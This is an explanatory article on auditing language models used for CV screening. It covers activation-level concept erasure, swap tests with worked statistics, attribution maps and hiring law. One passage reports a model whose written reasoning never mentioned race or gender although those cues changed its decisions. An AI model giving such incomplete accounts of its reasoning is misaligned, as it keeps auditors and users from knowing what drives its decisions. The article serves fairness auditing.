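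The method also requires someone to decide which features are legitimate. Yu and colleagues count years of experience as a qualification, but women may have less because they cared for children. A hobby such as netball fits neither of their groups, so an auditor would have to assign it to one.

### Removing the concept from the model's activity

Twenty weak cues in a CV may all contribute to one internal representation of gender. If so, an auditor can test their combined effect by removing that representation, without listing the words. This differs from ablating single heads or neurons because the representation can be spread across many neurons.

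The simplest version is a linear projection. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token in some layer, and let u be a direction for gender, scaled to length 1. The product h · u measures how far h points along that direction. The edited activity is

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

which makes h′ · u equal to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

As with single neurons, however, zero can be far outside the normal range. Karvonen and Marks therefore move h · u to b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages (4 if men average 5 and women average 3):

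h′ = h − (h · u − b)u.

They compute u by taking the difference between the groups' average activity, dividing each number in it by its standard deviation, and rescaling the result to length 1. They apply the edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. In early trials, setting the values to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

They first showed that a fair result in a simple test can be misleading. Given short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared across the open and commercial models they tested, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the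 gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points when they added Meta's details.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. In the open models, the internal edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1.

This is fairly strong evidence that the gaps depended on information along the race and gender directions. The edit also works when the attribute is only implied, as the experiment with college affiliations showed, but it doesn't identify which words supplied the information. An auditor could find out by removing one category of words at a time and measuring how much the edit's effect shrinks.

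An internal difference between groups is weaker evidence than a change in decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that internal signals that influenced hiring rates differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates didn't differ significantly. An auditor who measured only the internal signals could therefore have reported a hiring gap that the study didn't find.

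### What the edit can miss or damage

Removing one direction may leave the attribute recoverable. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the condition for blocking every linear classifier, which is that the edited activity h′ must have zero covariance with the applicant's gender z, or Cov(h′, z) = 0. But a later layer of a language model can also do nonlinear calculations. Suppose two internal numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Each number can average zero in both groups, so subtracting one group's averages from the other's finds no direction to remove. The product of the two numbers still reveals gender, because it is positive for women and negative for men.

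If an edit doesn't change a decision, the model may still rely on gender in a way that the edit missed. On Parasurama and Sedoc's résumés, an older method that removes a gender direction from the representations of single words lowered the AUROC for predicting gender only from 0.68 to 0.67.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a neural network to remove nonlinear information too. The network learns to produce a version of the activity that is statistically independent of gender, but that a second network can use to rebuild the original activity when given the gender. On BERT's representations of the *Bias in Bios* texts, a new classifier then predicted gender correctly only about 56 percent of the time, roughly chance. Another classifier still predicted occupation with about 74 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent after the best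 earlier method removed a similar amount of gender information.

When gender and occupation are correlated, no method can remove all information about gender and keep all information about occupation. In these biographies, about 15 percent of surgeons are women, so knowing that someone is a surgeon is evidence about their gender. Simai and colleagues warn that removing a concept "is not a fairness guarantee".

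The same correlation makes a positive result harder to interpret. If an applicant's score changes after the edit, the model may have been using gender, or the edit may have removed some of its information about her work. Holstege and colleagues reduce this damage with a projection that also preserves the covariance between the activity and a chosen task label, such as occupation. The choice of projection usually matters in an audit, because the model stays fixed. If someone instead retrains a linear classifier after the projection, with no restrictions on its weights, the choice makes no difference because the classifier can compensate.

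Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a general knowledge test, to measure the wider damage from their edits. Accuracy fell by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. A small drop on MMLU doesn't rule out damage to the model's judgement of CVs. An auditor can check for such damage by making edits of the same size along random directions, and by testing whether the edited model still prefers clearly qualified applicants to unqualified ones.

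## What should an audit for reliance contain, and what can a map add to it?

An audit for reliance should start with swap tests and then use a map. A swap test measures the effect that a claim of reliance is about, whereas a map at best predicts it. But swap tests cover only the features the auditor has thought of, and a map can suggest others to test.

### State the claim, the population and the output

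An audit should state a testable claim, such as "When this model screens applicants for accounting jobs with the company's current prompt, replacing a female first name with a male one changes the share who advance." This specifies the change, the population, the prompt and the output, whereas "The model relies on gender" is too vague. The auditor should write the claim down before running anything, because otherwise they may be tempted to try several versions and report the most striking one.

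An audit's result can depend on which output it tests. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a male name and one with a female name, and asked which applicant was better qualified. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When they rated each CV on its own from 1 to 10, women's average score was only negligibly higher. An auditor of software that scores applicants one at a time should therefore test those scores rather than choices between two CVs.

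The prompt can matter as much. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very little racial or gender bias in three models' judgements of résumés, even with weaker candidates and culture-fit language in the prompt. With a casual prompt, however, it found a modest preference for applicants who seemed more experienced. Karvonen and Marks likewise found gaps only after adding realistic details about the employer. The auditor should use the company's actual prompt and repeat the test whenever that prompt changes.

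The CVs should come from the real applicant pool if possible. If the auditor writes 1,000 excellent CVs, the model may advance all of them whatever the name, and the audit would then understate the average effect of swapping names. A sample of only borderline CVs would overstate it, because swaps mostly change decisions about borderline applicants.

A claim that a model does *not* rely on a feature also needs a number. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. If that threshold is 1 percentage point and the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 0.6, the auditor can report that any gap is probably too small to matter. An interval from −3 to 4 also includes zero, but it is too wide to support that conclusion.

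### Run swap tests on many cases

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) put 12 male and 12 female first names on 60 Japanese-style résumés and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Female names raised the overall score by 0.162 points on average (95 percent interval 0.121 to 0.203). The gap was largest for GPT-4o and not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore names and gender did not significantly reduce the gap.

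The scores also varied at random. When the researchers replaced every name with the same placeholder, which made the male and female prompts identical, the two scores still differed 17 percent of the time, even at the most repeatable setting. These differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the average gender gap. One changed score is therefore weak evidence about one applicant, and a claim about an individual decision requires many runs on the same CV.

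In Hoffstedde and colleagues' test, the two versions differed only in the name, so removing it had to remove the gap. They conclude that the name was the main source of gender information, because removing it removed almost the entire gap, but the result doesn't show that a real CV without a name is free of gender cues.

Placeholders can also cause problems. GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, so Hoffstedde and colleagues left the model out of that comparison. An auditor should report refusals, since the cases a model answers may differ from those it refuses. When Rozado relabelled the men "Candidate A" and the women "Candidate B", several models slightly preferred Candidate A. Alternating the labels between men and women produced equal selection rates. Most models also favoured whichever applicant came first in the prompt, so an auditor who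 compares CVs side by side has to run each pair in both orders.

An audit that finds no gap also needs evidence that it could have detected one. *Minimal But Conditional* includes a positive control, which confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality. A model that gives a strong CV and a poor one the same score will probably also score the male and female versions of a CV the same, so those equal scores would not be evidence of fairness.

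### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 CVs from applicants for an accounting job and makes two versions of each that differ only in the first name. Each CV gets a different pair of male and female names. The model makes these decisions:

| | Female version advances | Female version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Male version advances | 240 | 60 |
| Male version rejected | 35 | 665 |

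The model advances 300 male versions and 275 female ones, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. In 905 pairs the name made no difference. If gender didn't matter, the other 95 pairs should split about evenly between those where only the man advances and those where only the woman does. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the actual split is too uneven to be chance:

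(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 625/95 = 6.58.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The 95 percent interval for the gap is

[25 ± 1.96 × √(95 − 25²/1,000)] / 1,000,

or 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The evidence for a gap is therefore fairly strong, but its size is quite uncertain.

Pairing the CVs makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had put male names on 1,000 CVs and female names on 1,000 different ones, the same totals of 300 and 275 would have given a p-value of about 0.22, because differences between the CVs would have obscured the effect of the names.

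Even with pairs, 1,000 CVs is a modest sample. If the true rates matched those in this example, a test with 300 pairs would have about a 29 percent chance of reaching the usual 5 percent significance level. With 1,000 pairs the chance would be about 73 percent, and raising it to 90 percent would take about 1,600 pairs. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores names.

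McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If every pair used "James" and "Emily", the result might apply only to those two names, and an auditor couldn't tell from the p-value. An auditor who uses a dozen names, each on many CVs, should use a statistical model that allows for differences between names, as Hoffstedde and colleagues did.

Suppose the auditor then replaces each male name with another male name, and the decision changes for 78 CVs, 40 in one direction and 38 in the other. Many of the original 95 changes would probably have happened with any new name, or even on a second run with the same name, so the evidence about gender is the uneven split between 60 and 35 rather than the total.

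Finally, the auditor makes an attribution map of each CV and averages the scores. The first name ranks fourteenth, behind features such as the accounting degree, years of payroll experience and the phrase "career break". The auditor can draw the following conclusions:

| Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Only the male version advances in 60 pairs, and only the female version in 35 | A male name raises the share who advance by 2.5 points (0.6 to 4.4) for this model, job and prompt | The same gap for other jobs, prompts or models |
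| Changing the name's gender changes 95 decisions | A new name of the other gender changed the decision on 9.5 percent of the CVs in this run | Gender decided all 95 |
| Changing to another male name changes 78 decisions | Many of the 95 changes are probably due to the particular name or to random variation | Gender has no effect |
| The name ranks fourteenth on the average map | Thirteen features have higher average scores with this method and these settings | The name doesn't matter, or matters less than those thirteen |

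The map and the swap test are consistent. A name that changes the outcome by 2.5 points may well have less influence than a degree, and fourteenth is a high rank in a CV of several hundred words. But if the company cited the thirteen higher-ranked features as evidence that the model ignores names, the swap test would refute that claim.

If the results were reversed, with no gap in the swap test and the name at the top of the map, the auditor should still base the claim about names on the swap test. The high rank would be a reason to look further because, for instance, the name might change the model's score without moving many applicants across the cut-off, or it might matter only in comparison with a blank.

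### Test the map on a planted cue

Before using a map to look for other cues, the auditor should check that the map can find a known cue of about the same strength in the same model. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the method works badly on this model.

The auditor can plant a cue without retraining the model by adding a rule to the prompt, such as "slightly prefer applicants who play chess". The auditor adds "plays chess" to some of the CVs, then swaps in another hobby to confirm that the phrase affects decisions. If the phrase changes far more decisions than the names did, the rule is too strong for a fair test and needs weaker wording. Mentioning chess twice in each of these CVs would also test whether the map can detect a redundant cue.

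Suppose the auditor finds 100 CVs in which "plays chess" changed the decision, and compares the map's score for chess with its score for another hobby in the same CV. If chess scores higher in 90 of them, the map can detect a cue of this strength. If chess scores higher in only 55, the map is barely better than chance, and a low rank for the name is almost no evidence that the model ignored it.

Passing this test supports the map only modestly, because a model may process an explicit instruction differently from an association it learned in training. Auditors who have the model's weights can also train a copy to use a planted cue, but the copy then differs slightly from the model the company uses.

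### Use the map to find more suspects

If the map passes, its main use is to suggest features the auditor hadn't considered. The auditor can average the scores for each word or phrase over several hundred CVs and look for high scores that the job doesn't explain. Adding up scores by category, such as hobbies, places and gaps in employment, also helps because many weak cues can matter together.

The auditor should choose suspect phrases from one half of the CVs and test them on the other half. A phrase may rank highly in the first half partly by luck, and testing it on the same CVs would count that luck as evidence.

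Testing many features also produces false positives. If a model relies on none of 20 phrases, tests at the 5 percent significance level will still flag about one of them on average. Holm's method, which Hoffstedde and colleagues used for their main tests, corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20 (0.0025), the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on. The p-value of 0.01 for names in the worked example would fail the first comparison, but the auditor doesn't need the correction there because the claim was about names from the beginning. If a map had suggested names along with 19 other features, the same p-value would be much less convincing.

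A map can also help an auditor choose which CVs to examine first, because Wang and colleagues found that swaps changed predictions most where gradient scores were high. A map can't replace swap tests for comparing products from different vendors, since average scores did not reliably identify the fairest model.

### Test the suspects and possible proxies

The auditor should then remove or replace each suspect word or phrase, do the same to random tokens of the same type and length, and compare the effects. Suppose the map highlights "career break", "part-time" and "returned to work". Removing any one of them raises the share of applicants who advance by less than half a percentage point, which is no more than removing a comparable phrase does. Removing all three raises it by 4 points, while removing three comparable phrases raises it by 0.6. The model therefore relies on information the phrases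 share, and the auditor would have missed this by testing them only one at a time.

Next, the auditor can test whether the career break is a proxy for gender by making four versions of each CV, with a male or female name and with or without the break. If the break lowers the share who advance by 4 points for female names and not at all for male names, the model treats the break differently depending on gender. If it lowers the share by 4 points for both, the model penalises breaks in general.

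A career-break penalty that the model applies equally to everyone can still harm women more. If 20 percent of female applicants and 5 percent of male applicants have had a career break, a penalty of 4 points lowers the women's average score by 0.8 points and the men's by 0.2. The penalty then accounts for a gap of 0.6 points between the groups. Whether it is justified depends on the job and the law.

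Swapping names can't detect this kind of gap, because both versions of a CV contain the same career break. The auditor should also compare average outcomes for real women and men. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can also remove the gender direction, as Karvonen and Marks did. This lets the auditor look for reliance on implied gender without listing every cue.

### Report the effects and the settings

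An audit report should give the size and uncertainty of each effect, not just whether it was statistically significant. For example, "A male name raised the share who advanced by 2.5 points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 4.4)" is much more useful than "we detected gender bias". The report should also include the tests that detected no effect.

A map needs more explanation because so many choices affect it. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to assumptions that researchers rarely state, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input the method uses. They argue that a map is meaningful only together with such assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a language model, an auditor should report at least:

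- the exact model version and prompt
- the output that the map explains
- the attribution method, its baseline and the number of steps or samples
- how the method combines scores across embedding dimensions and tokens
- whether the map shows signs and how it scales the colours
- how well the map found the planted cue

These details would let another auditor repeat the analysis, but they don't make the map trustworthy. A developer can train a model so that the map shows little or no reliance on the feature while the model still uses it.

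Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate map, since a word's length and the colours of its neighbours affect how important it seems. Schuff and colleagues found that using bar charts instead of colours reduced some of these distortions. An auditor should at least print the scores next to the words.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl showed people a model's predictions of occupations from short biographies. How fair the predictions seemed depended on which words the explanation highlighted. Highlighting gendered words made people more likely to override predictions that matched gender stereotypes, but didn't help them distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

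A heatmap of one CV with "She" in bright red could therefore persuade a company, a court or a journalist that a model is unfair, even if the decision would have been the same for a man. A map that highlights only job-related words could persuade them just as strongly that the model is fair. An auditor who prints such a map should put the same CV's swap test result beside it.

### Models available only through an API

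Many companies use models that they can reach only through an API, which lets software send a prompt and receive an answer without access to the model's internals. An auditor can still run swap tests, because they need only the answers. Gradient and attention maps require access to the internals, so an auditor may be tempted to make the map on an open model instead.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), which compares eleven models on yes-or-no questions, gives strong reasons against this. The effects of deleting single words in one model explained a median of about 17 percent of the variation in those effects in another (r² = 0.168). For the models' answers, the same measure was 0.719. So two models can usually give the same answer and still respond quite differently when a word such as "she" is deleted.

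The two models agree on answers partly because both often know the correct one. In the version of the experiment that deleted whole sentences, agreement on answers was 0.718 overall, but only 0.498 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.407 among those where it was "false". So an open model that accepts and rejects mostly the same applicants as the company's model may not be a good substitute for explaining the company's decisions.

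Attention maps are even more misleading here because they look consistent across models. Average attention to each word had a median agreement of 0.801 between open models, but it explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in the effects of deleting words. An auditor who found the same attention map in three open models could easily mistake this agreement for evidence about the closed model.

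An open model is more helpful as a substitute when one sentence largely determines the answer. *Surrogate Fidelity* also uses Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the one-third of prompts where a single part of the text most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was correct 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for choosing by word overlap and 29 percent for guessing. In the remaining prompts, it was correct 47 percent of the time. A hiring decision usually depends on many parts of a CV, so it is probably more like the remaining prompts. The paper recommends measuring how well a substitute works instead of assuming it does.

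Auditors often don't need a substitute. If the API returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens, the auditor can calculate

log P(yes) − log P(no),

which equals the difference between the two logits. Recording how this number changes when each word is missing gives an occlusion map of the company's own model.

But some APIs don't return probabilities, which is why the study had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families. With these APIs, the auditor has to run each version of the CV repeatedly and count the decisions. Measuring a change in the rejection rate to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 770 runs per version, or more than 460,000 runs to test every token in a 600-token CV. Deleting whole sections or swapping a short list of words is much more practical.

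### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The law doesn't require attribution maps or swap tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that employers' considerable discretion over whether the law covers them has limited its effect.

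Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use. Article 86 doesn't mention attribution maps or any other technical method, and a company that offered a map as its explanation would still have to show that the map describes the decision correctly.

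The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it didn't postpone Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, also reads the amendments as not changing the dates of duties they don't address.

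Article 86 therefore appears to be in force already, but applicants may not be able to use it fully yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start in December 2027. The amended Act also generally exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before then, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear how far the right to an explanation applies to today's hiring software.

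The amendments also allow companies that develop or use AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or religion, to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. One condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. A swap test on invented CVs doesn't need sensitive data, but an audit that compares outcomes for real ethnic groups does.

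### What outcome audits miss

An outcome audit of the kind New York requires can detect gaps caused by cues nobody has thought of, but it can also miss large disparities. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics then ran the results through machine-learning models, some of which were used for several positions, to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

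Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold that US agencies commonly use to flag possible discrimination. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. These positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

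Pooling hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The model recommends 60 men and 30 women for the first, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. The pooled impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.5. Combining the positions into broad occupational groups still hid most of the disparities in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York's guidance on audits using data from several employers appears to have auditors merge all of it. The same cancellation could occur in a swap test, so an auditor should report results for each job separately.

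The impact ratio can also miss an effect that a swap test detects. In the worked example, 27.5 percent of the female versions and 30 percent of the male versions advanced, so the ratio is 0.92 and the model passes. If both versions had advanced in only 5 pairs instead of 240, the rates would have been 4 and 6.5 percent and the ratio 0.62. The model would have failed, even though the name would have changed as many decisions in each direction as before.

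Missing data is another problem. About 60 percent of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. For this reason, they expect their figures to understate the number of affected applicants.

An audit of a single employer also can't show whether the same people face rejection everywhere. Among applicants to ten positions that pymetrics screened, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than independent decisions would produce. In data from an earlier experiment with 108 large US companies that did not all depend on one screening vendor, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

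The data can't show why the pymetrics models recommended fewer Black applicants for some positions. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and a low impact ratio doesn't establish that a model used race or a proxy for it. Finding the cause would require changing the game measurements that the models took as inputs and checking which changes narrowed the gap.
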